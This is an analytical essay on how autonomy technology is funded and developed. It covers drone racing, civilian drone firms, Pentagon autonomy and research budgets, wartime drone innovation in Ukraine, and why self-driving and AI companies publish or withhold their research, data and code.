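Racing also has a simple score, lap time, so researchers can try a new idea and know whether it helped. Scoring a car that has to be safe, considerate and reasonably quick is much harder.

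### What a race leaves out

Drone-racing software usually knows the course in advance. MAVLab's system relied on a map of the gates and on the gates being rectangular, while a human pilot can adapt to a new gate shape immediately.

The California semi-final was harder in that nobody knew exactly where the gates would be. Remānguys, a Czech company, finished ninth by having its drone find one gate, fly carefully through it and only then look for the next. A team from Kazakhstan had its drone set off at full speed, and it hit the frame of the first gate. Most of the speed in the earlier races evidently depended on knowing the track.

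Indoor races also avoid the weather, and the organisers of the AI Grand Prix promised consistent lighting. One of TII's researchers told Dajani that unfamiliar light can confuse a drone's camera and that another drone nearby can disturb its sensors enough to make it lose control. In a four-drone race that January, two drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished.

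Reliability is the largest omission from race results. MAVLab's most dependable network succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware faults and development work. That rate is fine for a racing team, which can choose its fastest run, but a delivery service making 1,000 flights a day would have more than 100 failures daily. Race results also don't account for noise, energy use or the price of the aircraft, which matter a great deal to a business.

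### From student projects to products

Universities have contributed more to commercial drones than racing results suggest. In 2008 Lorenz Meier, a student at ETH Zurich, wanted to build a drone that could navigate with a camera. The available flight-control boards were not good enough, so he and fellow students made their own. Their work led to Pixhawk, a family of open hardware designs, and PX4, the autopilot software that runs on them. PX4 keeps an aircraft stable, estimates its position and follows a planned route.

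The licence for PX4 allows companies to use the software in their products without publishing their changes. Many manufacturers have therefore been able to start from the same code, and some contribute improvements. Meier co-founded Auterion in 2017 to sell software and services based on PX4, but PX4 itself remained open. Unlike Uber's hiring at Carnegie Mellon, PX4 gave a whole industry, including competing companies, access to university work.

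Skydio, a Californian drone maker, drew on its founders' university research. Adam Bry and Abraham Bachrach had worked on autonomous flight as graduate students at MIT, where they flew a small plane around a parking garage without GPS. After working on Google's delivery drones, they founded Skydio in 2014 with Matt Donahoe, who had also studied at MIT. Its first drone went on sale in 2018 for $2,499. It used 12 navigation cameras to map its surroundings as it flew, and could follow a runner through trees.

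Even DJI has university roots, as Frank Wang worked on helicopter flight control as a student in Hong Kong before founding the company in 2006. In all three cases, students worked on a problem before there was much of a market for the solution, roughly as the theory predicts.

### What the companies added

DJI's main contribution was to turn a hobbyist's kit into a reliable product. Its Phantom, launched in 2013, came ready to fly and used satellite positioning to hover in place. DJI developed its own flight controllers, camera mounts and radio links, so it could improve them together and keep prices low. 3D Robotics, a US company that manufactured Pixhawk boards, launched a rival consumer drone in 2015. Its open technology was good, but the company could not match DJI's manufacturing and stopped making drones the following year.

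Skydio made obstacle avoidance work in many directions at once, in ordinary outdoor places that were new to the software. Racing drones still can't do this anywhere near their top speed. But DJI was working on the same problem and had sold a drone with forward-facing obstacle sensors in 2016.

Zipline, another Californian company, built a complete delivery service. It began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, using small fixed-wing aircraft that dropped packages by parachute. The aircraft flew above most obstacles, which kept navigation fairly simple, as Cummings's account of drones at altitude would suggest. Zipline still had to launch and recover aircraft all day, keep them away from other air traffic, persuade regulators that they were safe and get each package to the right place.

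The delivery service has stronger evidence of usefulness than any racing result. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues studied almost 13,000 blood orders in Rwanda and estimated in 2022 that delivery by drone was at least 79 minutes faster on average than by road. Fewer units of blood also expired.

### What civilian buyers have paid for

By January 2026 Zipline had made more than two million commercial deliveries, an impressive total for a drone company. Waymo gave about three-quarters as many rides in California in September 2026 alone. Public money has also been important to Zipline. Rwanda's government was its first major customer, and in November 2025 the US State Department agreed to provide up to $150 million for its expansion in Africa.

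Farming is a larger market than delivery. DJI's agricultural division estimated that about 400,000 of its drones were in use at the end of 2024, many of them for spraying crops. They save labour and can work on steep or muddy ground. Most of this work is following a planned route over an open field, so farmers have had little reason to pay for the kind of flying needed to win drone races.

Regulation has also reduced demand for autonomy. For most of the industry's history, US rules generally required a pilot to keep a drone in sight unless the operator had special permission. A company that must pay someone to watch each drone saves little by making the drone fly itself. Autonomy becomes much more valuable when one person can supervise many drones from a distance.

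Consumers mostly wanted a good flying camera. They paid for some autonomy, including steady hovering, automatic return and person-following, but they also cared about picture quality, battery life and price. Skydio's drones were excellent at avoiding obstacles, yet the company left the consumer market in 2023.

It now sells mainly to police forces, utilities, the armed forces and other organisations. US restrictions on Chinese drones help it compete with DJI for public contracts. These customers also have better reasons to pay for autonomy than consumers do. A utility can save money if an employee with little flying experience can send a drone close to a pylon, whereas a holidaymaker can usually fly somewhere with fewer obstacles.

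## What military money buys

Armed forces have a stronger reason than most civilian customers to pay for autonomy, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Their money reaches developers through research grants, prizes, development contracts and bulk purchases.

Research grants pay a university or laboratory to work on a question. They rarely speed up any particular product, but the researchers can usually publish their results and have some freedom over what they study. For example, the US Navy's research office helped to fund ALVINN, a program that steered a van along a road and was of little use on ships.

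Prizes and development contracts pay for working systems. DARPA's driving contests made research faster and more open, and drew people to a problem that few had been working on. But under an ordinary development contract, the buyer usually decides in advance what it wants, and the company keeps much of what it learns to itself.

Large military orders pay for production, factories and frequent revisions of a product already in use. The prospect of such orders should also draw companies into research at an earlier stage. But the orders give the seller no reason to publish, and the buyer's requirements largely determine which problems the engineers work on.

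The latest US budget request would greatly increase spending on military drones while reducing basic and applied research.

### The autonomy budget

In June 2025, Pentagon officials gave a separate total for autonomy for the first time, when they requested $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026. Griffin (2026) lists $9.4 billion of this for aircraft, $1.7 billion for maritime systems and $1.2 billion for AI integration. The total covers programmes from across the armed services. Congress funds these programmes separately, so there is no single approved figure to compare with the request.

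The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that took over from a programme called Replicator, had $226 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much, according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now also calls itself.

It would be wrong to conclude that autonomy spending is about to quadruple from $13.4 billion. The earlier figure covers many programmes, while the later one covers a single office. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also describes most of the money as a "multi-year investment". It divides $53.6 billion of the request as follows:

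| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending sites against other people's drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying drones in a war zone | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Training, exercises and staff | 4.3 | 8% |

All of this money is in the Pentagon's R&D account, although much of it would pay for equipment and logistics. The same account includes a $24 billion request to expand supplies of critical minerals. Anyone who compared R&D totals as Cummings did would therefore greatly overestimate how much military research is going on. The clearest spending on autonomy itself is the $4.5 billion for software, which alone is twice the Pentagon's request for all basic research.

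Only $1 billion of the group's request is discretionary spending, which Congress provides through yearly appropriations. The other 98% is mandatory spending. The Pentagon hopes to get it through a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the armed services committees of both houses and the House appropriations committee had each backed the $1 billion by the summer. This was not a rejection of the $53.6 billion, because their bills deal with discretionary spending. The Senate committee's bill would also limit the group's funds until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws required.

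Congress could pass a second large reconciliation bill for defence, having passed one in 2025 that provided about $152 billion. But Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force officials in April to put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental request. By late October the reconciliation bill's passage was in doubt, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. In early December Congress was still considering changes to the yearly defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The $1 billion figure is not final, but for now it is a much better guide to the group's 2027 budget than $54 billion.

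The start-up money for a new Autonomous Warfare Command also depends on reconciliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for the command in September 2026, to bring the Pentagon's drone work together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating. If the command sets drone requirements for all the services, it will have a good deal of influence over what companies develop.

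### The size of the research cuts

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut basic research by $207 million, or 9%, from $2.352 billion in regular appropriations for 2026 to $2.145 billion. Some published figures for the cut are as high as $3.7 billion, but the Pentagon's R-1 tables, which list its R&D programmes one by one, show that $207 million is right. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* also reports that figure. If the 2026 total includes $49.5 million from the 2025 reconciliation law, the cut is $257 million, or 11%.

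A cut of $3.7 billion is impossible because it exceeds the whole basic research budget. The figure comes from Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?*, which appeared after the White House published an outline of its request on 3 April. The Pentagon did not release its detailed figures until 21 April. The two sets of numbers differ for every part of the department:

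| Basic research, millions of dollars | 2026 appropriation | 2027 request | Change in the R-1 | Change in Defense One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 525 | 396 | −129 | −173 |
| Navy | 597 | 525 | −71 | −529 |
| Air Force | 408 | 388 | −20 | −150 |
| Space Force | 36 | 35 | −1 | −2,600 |
| Defence-wide | 786 | 800 | +14 | −202 |
| Total | 2,352 | 2,145 | −207 | About −3,700 |

The Space Force explains most of the gap. Its basic research budget was $36 million, so it could not have lost $2.6 billion from basic research. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' official *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation* shows similarly small amounts for earlier years.

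MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported the same $2.6 billion item and a total cut of more than $3 billion. The mistake therefore probably began in the early budget documents, perhaps because they miscategorized other Space Force spending. The Washington think tank CSIS also gave a figure of $3 billion in its *Innovation Lightbulb* commentary on the early outline.

The cut to applied research is larger, at $1.07 billion, or 15%. It rises to $1.85 billion, or 23%, if the 2026 figure includes reconciliation money. Basic and applied research together would fall by 13% from their regular appropriations. That is a serious cut, but much smaller than the one-third in Defense One's headline.

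Some university programmes would lose a larger share. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force each have a budget line called University Research Initiatives, which helps pay for joint research teams, equipment and fellowships. According to the R-1, these lines had $260 million in regular appropriations for 2026, and the request for 2027 is $169 million, 35% less. The Navy requested nothing for its line.

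The Air Force also requested nothing for a university research centre on tactical autonomy, which received $6.2 million in 2026. The Army requested nothing for 2027 for its three research lines named after AI and machine learning, which had a total of $68 million in 2026. Some of this work may continue under other headings, because the services often rearrange their budgets. But the Army's research is clearly changing direction. Its request for advanced technology to counter small drones rises from $8 million to $157 million.

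DARPA is an exception to the proposed cuts. Its request of $5.04 billion is 17% above its regular appropriation for 2026, so the Pentagon is not withdrawing from ambitious research altogether. Congress may also refuse the cuts. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $5.77 billion for applied research and Congress provided $7.16 billion. Congress also provided slightly more than requested for basic research.

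Defense One suggests that companies might make up some of the difference. Technology firms that sell to both military and civilian customers spend more of their own money on R&D than traditional defence contractors do, and venture capital for defence start-ups is rising. CSIS argues that private money cannot replace public research, because companies rarely have a reason to fund work driven purely by curiosity. Its example is federally funded research in atomic physics, which led to the atomic clock and made satellite navigation possible.

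CSIS has the better argument on basic research. The sum is small for the technology industry, since Waymo alone borrowed 24 times as much in autumn 2026. But companies would still face the problems that Nelson and Arrow described. They are more likely to replace applied research that is close to something they already plan to sell.

### Whether defence R&D displaces private R&D

Public money could also discourage private research. If the Pentagon pays a company to do work it would have done anyway, the company can spend less of its own money. Military projects may also take engineers away from civilian ones. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public research gives companies new ideas, laboratories or trained staff that make further research worthwhile.

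It is hard to tell which effect is stronger because governments don't choose industries at random. They may support an industry that is already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is, or one in trouble, which would make it look less effective.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen addressed this problem using data on industries in rich countries and separate data on French companies. Defence R&D often rises or falls for political reasons, such as the response to the attacks of September 2001, and some industries always receive more of it than others. The researchers used changes in each country's total defence R&D and each industry's usual share to predict how much public money the industry would receive. They then tested whether these predicted changes affected private R&D.

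They found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D raised privately funded R&D in the same industry or company by about 5–6%, an effect called crowding in. Suppose an industry receives $1 billion from the government and spends $2 billion of its own. An extra $100 million of public money would then lead it to spend roughly $100–120 million more of its own.

Moretti and colleagues also found that companies employed more R&D staff, so the money did not merely raise wages. An earlier study by Austan Goolsbee, in 1998, however, found that federal R&D spending significantly raised the pay of US scientists and engineers. He estimated that researchers who ignored this might overstate the benefits of R&D policy by 30–50%. The two results are compatible if the supply of engineers can grow over several years but not immediately. A sudden increase in military spending could therefore push up wages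 in robotics before it produced much extra research.

Private R&D also rose in the same industries in other countries, which suggests that useful knowledge crossed borders despite military secrecy. The extra private research raised productivity.

This is good evidence against the idea that military money generally replaces private effort. The study covers R&D funding, so it doesn't show that buying drones would have the same effect. The effects of R&D funding are also hard to separate from those of weapons orders when both rise during a military build-up. And the study doesn't compare defence spending with the same amount spent on civilian research, which might have encouraged even more private investment.

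### Letting companies choose the topic

The design of a contract can matter as much as its size. Howell, Rathje and colleagues studied this in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), using a US Air Force programme for small companies. The programme's traditional competitions asked for a particular technology, such as a new coating for aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which companies proposed whatever they thought it might find useful. It kept running the traditional ones, so the researchers could compare the two over the same period.

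Howell and colleagues compared companies that scored just high enough to win an award with companies that just missed. These companies are likely to be similar in most other ways, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would not have isolated the award's effect, because the winners were probably better companies to begin with.

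Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting venture capital by about five percentage points. It raised the chance of a later defence contract outside the small-business programme by seven or eight points, a sign that the armed forces were adopting more of the technology. Winning a traditional competition had neither benefit and mainly made a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

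Howell and colleagues also found better results among traditional competitions with less specific topics, which suggests that giving applicants more freedom helped. Better applicants may explain part of the open competitions' success, since those competitions attracted younger companies and more companies from centres of venture capital.

The study could follow the winners for only a few years because the open competitions were still new. The programme also covered far more than autonomy. Even so, the results fit the experience of DARPA's contests, which set a task and let the teams choose the method.

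Open competitions also change the direction of research. Start-ups usually propose something they can sell to civilians too, so civilian demand influences what the Air Force funds. This is less useful when the armed forces need something with no civilian buyers, such as drones that can work together under heavy jamming. A specific request may then be the only way to get anyone to work on the problem.

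### Wartime demand in Ukraine

Russia's invasion in 2022 created more demand for drones in Ukraine than a peacetime budget would have. Ukrainian officials have since counted about 500 domestic drone makers, up from a handful before the invasion. Defense One cites estimates of more than a thousand Ukrainian defence start-ups of all kinds.

Defense One says these companies have had "very limited government help" but also that the government allocated about $20 billion to military R&D in 2026. These statements are hard to reconcile. The $20 billion may include purchases of equipment, and a government that buys most of an industry's output is helping it a great deal.

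The companies also learn quickly. Many are small and talk directly with the soldiers who use their products. When Russian forces change their jamming, manufacturers by most accounts revise a drone's radio or software within weeks, while peacetime procurement can take years. Ukraine has also let military units earn points for confirmed results and spend them on equipment they choose in an online market, so a manufacturer whose drones stop working can quickly lose customers.

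This resembles the cycle that robotaxi companies hope for. In December 2024, Reuters reported in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews. That is over four times the length of the driving recordings in Waymo's scaling study, although raw video is much less useful for training than Waymo's processed scenes.

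Access to battlefield data is wider than access to robotaxi companies' data, but still restricted. In January 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, opened a secure system in which approved developers can train and test AI on battlefield data. Rival companies can therefore learn from the same recordings, whereas Waymo's competitors cannot use most of its data. University researchers outside Ukraine generally can't see or check the recordings.

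Much less of this flying is autonomous than the publicity might suggest. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, or about one in 200, had AI features. The share has probably grown since.

Even those drones were usually autonomous for only part of a flight. A person typically flew the drone and chose the target, and software took over near the end, when jamming was most likely to break the radio link. Bondar reported that such software could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Success rates from developers and military users may be optimistic, but a much smaller improvement would still be worth paying for.

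Many units have dealt with jamming more simply, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI. Soldiers choose whatever works soonest, so urgent demand can improve drones quickly without making them much more autonomous.

Military money has also favoured a particular kind of AI. Bondar describes developers who train small models on small datasets so that they can run on cheap, low-power chips. This engineering is useful and could benefit civilian drones, but it is far from open-ended study of how machines understand the world.

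### Do militaries still lag behind?

Much of what has happened since 2017 supports Cummings's claim that commercial autonomy had overtaken military work. Robotaxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic every day, and no armed force is known to have done anything comparable on the ground. In Ukraine, where armies have had strong reasons to automate quickly, people still flew almost all the drones in 2024. Many of those drones used civilian parts and open-source autopilot software.

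The Pentagon has also struggled to buy autonomous systems quickly. It announced the Replicator program in 2023, aiming to field thousands of them within two years, but reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. The group that replaced Replicator is now waiting for Congress to approve most of its budget.

The preference for piloted aircraft that Cummings described has weakened but not disappeared. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2027 request of $2.6 billion for uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside piloted fighters. The request for the F-47, a new piloted fighter, is $5.0 billion. The Navy chose an uncrewed aircraft for refuelling, a job Cummings thought a disappointing use for the X-47, and wants $1.75 billion for that programme.

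Armed forces have made progress on problems that few companies would have tackled for civilian customers. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force flew a modified F-16 under AI control against a piloted F-16 in mock combat, with safety pilots on board. The Air Force's R&D money for uncrewed jets would rise from $827 million in 2026 to $1.37 billion in 2027. Ukraine's drone manufacturers revise their products faster than most civilian drone companies need to.

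Cummings also expected the best engineers to keep leaving defence for richer industries. That prediction has not held up well. Investors have put billions of dollars into companies such as Anduril, which can compete for engineers when older contractors often could not. Some of the engineers she thought defence would lose now work on military autonomy for private companies that sell to the armed forces.

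Her claim still holds for autonomy in everyday use, where commercial companies are well ahead at running machines reliably among the public, year after year. It holds much less well for flying under attack or jamming, because civilian companies have had little reason to compete there.

Cummings's explanation needs more revision than her claim. She put most of the blame on money, but Replicator had strong political support and still fell short. A larger budget would let the Pentagon buy more drones and attract more companies, but it would not by itself make the software reliable enough for commanders to trust, or make a large bureaucracy learn as quickly as a Ukrainian workshop.

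## What companies publish and what they keep secret

Waymo has published the formula that relates its networks' errors to the computation used in training, but not the networks themselves or the 447,000 hours of driving data they were trained on. A firm in Aghion and colleagues' model would have kept all of this secret, but real companies publish a good deal, largely out of self-interest.

### Why a company publishes

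AI companies probably let their researchers publish mainly because it helps with recruitment. Researchers build careers on published work, so a company that forbids publishing has to pay them more or hire someone else. In Scott Stern's study of biologists, for example, jobs that let them publish tended to pay less.

Companies also do research to understand other people's discoveries. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that R&D produces inventions and also helps a firm use outside knowledge, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Any robotaxi company can download a university paper on a new kind of network, but to judge whether the network would work in a car, it needs people who have built something similar. Absorptive capacity is a better explanation for why firms do research than for why they publish it, but researchers who publish are more likely to hear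 about new results early and find university partners.

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature and adds patents, reputation and sales to the list of reasons. Publishing a method can stop a rival from patenting it. A paper can also help persuade customers and regulators that a product works, which is presumably one purpose of Waymo's crash studies.

Publishing research also helps investors judge a company, according to a study by David Wehrheim and two colleagues that the business school IESE describes. Press releases are promotional and hard to check, and investors can learn little from the current earnings of a biotechnology firm with no product yet. The current earnings of most robotaxi companies are similarly uninformative.

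Finally, a company gains if outsiders adopt its tests, tools or data. Researchers who test their methods on Waymo's recordings are working on the kind of problem Waymo needs to solve, while someone else pays for the research. If many researchers use the same test, it can become the field's standard.

### The cost of helping rivals

The main reason to stop publishing is that competitors use the results. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) measured this effect by looking for patents that cited any of 800,000 scientific articles published by US companies between 1980 and 2015. If a company's own patent cited its article, the company had probably used its research. A citation in another company's patent counted as help to a rival, and counted for more if the two companies sold similar products.

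An earlier version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020), describes the sample of 3,807 manufacturers. The researchers followed each company over time and controlled for its R&D spending and patents. Companies published more after using their own research and less after rivals used it.

A simple comparison could understate how much rivals' use of a company's research deters it from publishing, because when a field becomes promising, the company publishes more and its rivals also cite it more. Arora and colleagues used differences in R&D tax credits between US states to address this. A credit that makes research cheaper for a company's rivals leads them to patent more, and so to cite the company more, without making its own field more promising. With this method, a 10% rise in rivals' citations was associated with about 1.4%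 fewer articles from the company, roughly twice the drop estimated by the simple comparison. The researchers do not claim to have proved that the rise in citations caused the drop in articles.

Over the period, rivals' patents became about 350% more likely to cite a company's scientific research, while companies' citations of their own work rose by about 150%. Arora and colleagues calculate that these changes could explain up to 40% of the fall in corporate publishing.

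The estimate looks too high because it comes from multiplying the percentage increases by the estimated effects, which works only for small changes. An increase of 350% means 4.5 times as many citations, and 4.5^−0.146 is about 0.80, so publishing would fall by 20%, not by half. Companies' greater use of their own research would offset some of this (2.5^0.083 is about 1.08), leaving a fall of around 13%. Corporate articles fell by about 60% relative to sales, so the changes in citations would explain perhaps a fifth of the decline.

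Work that is useful inside a company tends to be useful outside it too, so a company cannot easily publish only what rivals will ignore. Articles that a company's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for articles they did not cite.

Rivals can also build quickly on published research. According to a former Bell Laboratories researcher quoted by Arora and colleagues, Xerox had years to develop photocopying almost alone because hardly anyone else was interested, whereas other laboratories made important discoveries within weeks of IBM scientists announcing high-temperature superconductors. AI is much closer to the second case, since a competent team can often reproduce a published method without building a factory. But the study's sample consists of manufacturers and ends in 2015, so it provides only indirect evidence about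 today's software companies.

Self-driving car companies generally publish ideas that are hard to exploit without a fleet and keep secret whatever would save a rival time or money, as we would expect if this reasoning applies to them.

### What self-driving companies release

University researchers were the first to share driving data on a large scale. In 2012 a German and an American institute released KITTI, a dataset they had recorded around Karlsruhe with a car fitted with sensors. They kept the answers to the test questions secret and ranked other people's methods on a public leaderboard. Several companies released their own datasets in 2019.

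| Dataset | Who released it | Year | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | 2012 | Non-commercial; adapted versions must carry the same licence |
| nuScenes | nuTonomy, now part of Motional | 2019 | Non-commercial, unless a company arranges a separate licence |
| Argoverse | Argo AI | 2019 | Non-commercial; adapted versions must carry the same licence |
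| Waymo Open | Waymo | 2019 | Non-commercial; no use in operating vehicles |

Under these limits, a student can use Waymo's data to develop a better way of detecting cyclists and publish it, and Waymo can then try the method. A start-up can read the paper too, but it cannot put a network trained on Waymo's data into its cars. The companies' published datasets are also tiny compared with what a robotaxi fleet collects, so they give rivals little help.

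Datasets also influence what university researchers work on, because academics tend to choose problems they can measure. For years, many of them tested planning methods on the nuScenes dataset. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could score well on this test using mainly the car's own speed and recent movement, and very little information about the road. In about three-quarters of the data, the car was driving more or less straight ahead. The test largely missed the difficult part of driving, but researchers had few alternatives. Waymo has since released about 4,000 short recordings of rare situations, which should make a better test.

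Companies publish many of their methods. Waymo's researchers have described networks for predicting other drivers' movements, and in a 2018 paper they explained why copying human drivers was not enough. Tesla has published much less in journals and at academic conferences, but in 2021 and 2022 it described its system in some detail at public events that it openly used for recruiting.

Some complete driving software is also open. A Nagoya University team released Autoware in 2015, and Baidu opened a version of its Apollo software in 2017. The start-up comma.ai planned to sell a self-driving kit, but cancelled it after the US road safety regulator demanded information about the kit's safety. In late 2016 the company released openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Anyone can now read openpilot's code, change it or sell products that use it. Comma.ai makes money from the device that runs openpilot,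 and uses drivers' recordings to train new versions.

NVIDIA has a similar motive for releasing Alpamayo, a driving model with about 10 billion parameters that explains its decisions in words. The company sells the chips and software that carmakers need to train and run such models, so it profits if more companies develop them. The model's initial licence allowed anyone to download the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) but not to use them commercially.

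The companies keep their most valuable things secret. Outsiders cannot inspect the current software in Waymo's or Tesla's robotaxis, the detailed maps Waymo's cars use, or more than a small sample of either company's recordings. Privacy is one reason to withhold the recordings, which show where people were and what they were doing. But even if a company blurred faces and number plates, as Waymo does in its open dataset, it could still have commercial reasons to withhold the rest.

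Data on failures is particularly valuable. Suppose a robotaxi drives ten million miles before it meets a situation that its software handles badly. If the company published the details, a rival could recreate the situation in a simulator the next day without driving those miles. NVIDIA's finding that the last few per cent of improvement takes the most driving suggests that such data is worth a great deal. Regulators and university safety researchers would also like to see this data more than any other.

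### Waymo's lawsuit against Uber

Companies can keep files secret more easily than they can retain employees. Anthony Levandowski, a founding member of Google's self-driving team, resigned in January 2016 and started Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto within months.

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. According to Quartz, Waymo claimed that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files, including designs for its lidar sensors, shortly before he left. Waymo said it had become suspicious when a supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's. Uber maintained that it had never received the files.

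Waymo and Uber settled on the fifth day of the trial, in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Waymo's parent company received 0.34% of Uber's shares, worth about $244.8 million. Uber promised not to use Waymo's technology but did not have to admit to theft. According to IndustryWeek, four days of testimony had shown how hard Waymo's allegations would be to prove. Evidence that an engineer took a file does not prove that his next employer built something from it.

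Federal prosecutors then charged Levandowski with 33 counts (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*), and he pleaded guilty to one. That count concerned an internal document that tracked the project's progress, CNN reported, not a lidar design. Judge William Alsup nevertheless called the crime "massive in scale" and in August 2020 sentenced him to 18 months in prison. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he was also fined $95,000 and ordered to pay about $756,500 in restitution. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

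Waymo had accused Uber of infringing its patents as well. Eric Swildens, an engineer with no connection to either company, spent about $6,000 of his own money challenging one of Waymo's lidar patents, and in 2018 the US patent office rejected most of the patent's claims. A company might prefer secrecy because a patent requires it to publish the invention and may not survive a challenge.

The case supports Arrow's doubt that firms can keep what they know to themselves. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can take years of experience to a rival, though not the former employer's files. The knowledge then reaches another company without becoming public, as it did when Uber hired roboticists from Carnegie Mellon.

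### What the law forces companies to reveal

Some of the best public information about robotaxis exists only because regulators require companies to report it. For example, the data on Waymo's miles driven without passengers and its requests for remote help comes from its filings in California.

| Report | What companies must disclose | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | Occasions during testing when the system failed or a test driver took over for safety | Leave out commercial driverless service |
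| California ride reports | Trips, mileage, collisions and other details of passenger service | Cover one state |
| US federal crash reports | Crashes involving driverless cars, and the more serious ones involving driver assistance | Do not give total mileage |

Disengagement reports are badly suited to ranking companies, though journalists often use them that way. Each company has some discretion over which takeovers count and can improve its figures by testing on easy roads. A careful test driver who takes over early also makes the system look worse than a driver who waits.

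California's rules for testing autonomous cars don't cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature, because Tesla calls it a level 2 system. For years after 2019, Tesla therefore reported no autonomous test miles in the state, even though its customers used the feature there every day.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in 2025 to replace disengagement reports with reports on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in the road. The public would learn more about problems that affect other road users. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the department within 72 hours. The state's utilities commission introduced more detailed requirements for ride reports in 2024.

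A 2021 federal order requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration relaxed it in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The agency also stopped requiring reports of some less serious driver-assistance crashes and set a $1,000 damage threshold for minor crashes involving driverless cars. Because the reports don't include mileage, a company with a large fleet can look dangerous simply because its cars drive more.

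Companies can also ask the agency to hide details they consider confidential. In 2025 Tesla did this with the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo let the agency publish its own. But in 2022 Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of its permit application secret, including how the company would handle emergencies, and a judge ruled in its favor. Both rivals and San Francisco residents could have learned something from those answers.

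Mandatory reports also depend on the company describing what happened accurately. Cruise's first report to the federal agency about its 2023 crash in San Francisco left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty. In a criminal case, it also admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Regulators eventually learned the truth because they were able to see a video of the crash.

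### Secrecy in military research

Unlike companies, governments can classify information, which makes it a crime to share it with anyone who lacks permission to see it. Even when the armed forces announce an experiment, they may leave out the result that researchers most want. DARPA and the US Air Force released footage of their 2023 F-16 mock combat, but would not say whether the AI or the human pilot won.

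Export controls also cover much unclassified work. Under US rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen counts as an export, even if both people are in the same American laboratory. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with electrically charged gas instead of moving flaps. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the research. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

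Most university research is exempt from export controls. A 1985 presidential directive set a policy that the government should normally not restrict unclassified basic and applied research if researchers would ordinarily publish the results. But a university can lose the exemption by signing a contract that lets the sponsor block publication. It may then have to keep foreign students off the project, which is a serious problem for American robotics laboratories because they depend heavily on foreign students. So export controls can affect which projects a laboratory takes on, as well as what it publishes.

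### Models and code across AI

AI companies as a whole have become less open about how they build their most important models. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which are those that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical importance. Stanford HAI reports, based on this list, that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Only four came with open-source training code, and the other 11 had restrictive licences or an unclear status. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code.

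Outsiders find it hard to reproduce a result or check safety claims without the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld the number of parameters, amount of data and length of training for several of the largest models.

These figures overstate how much companies' behaviour has changed. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, and companies now make nearly all of them, whereas universities used to make many more. The share of models with open code would have fallen even if every company and university had kept releasing code as often as before. But the shift from universities to companies does not explain why companies stopped disclosing details they used to publish, such as parameter counts.

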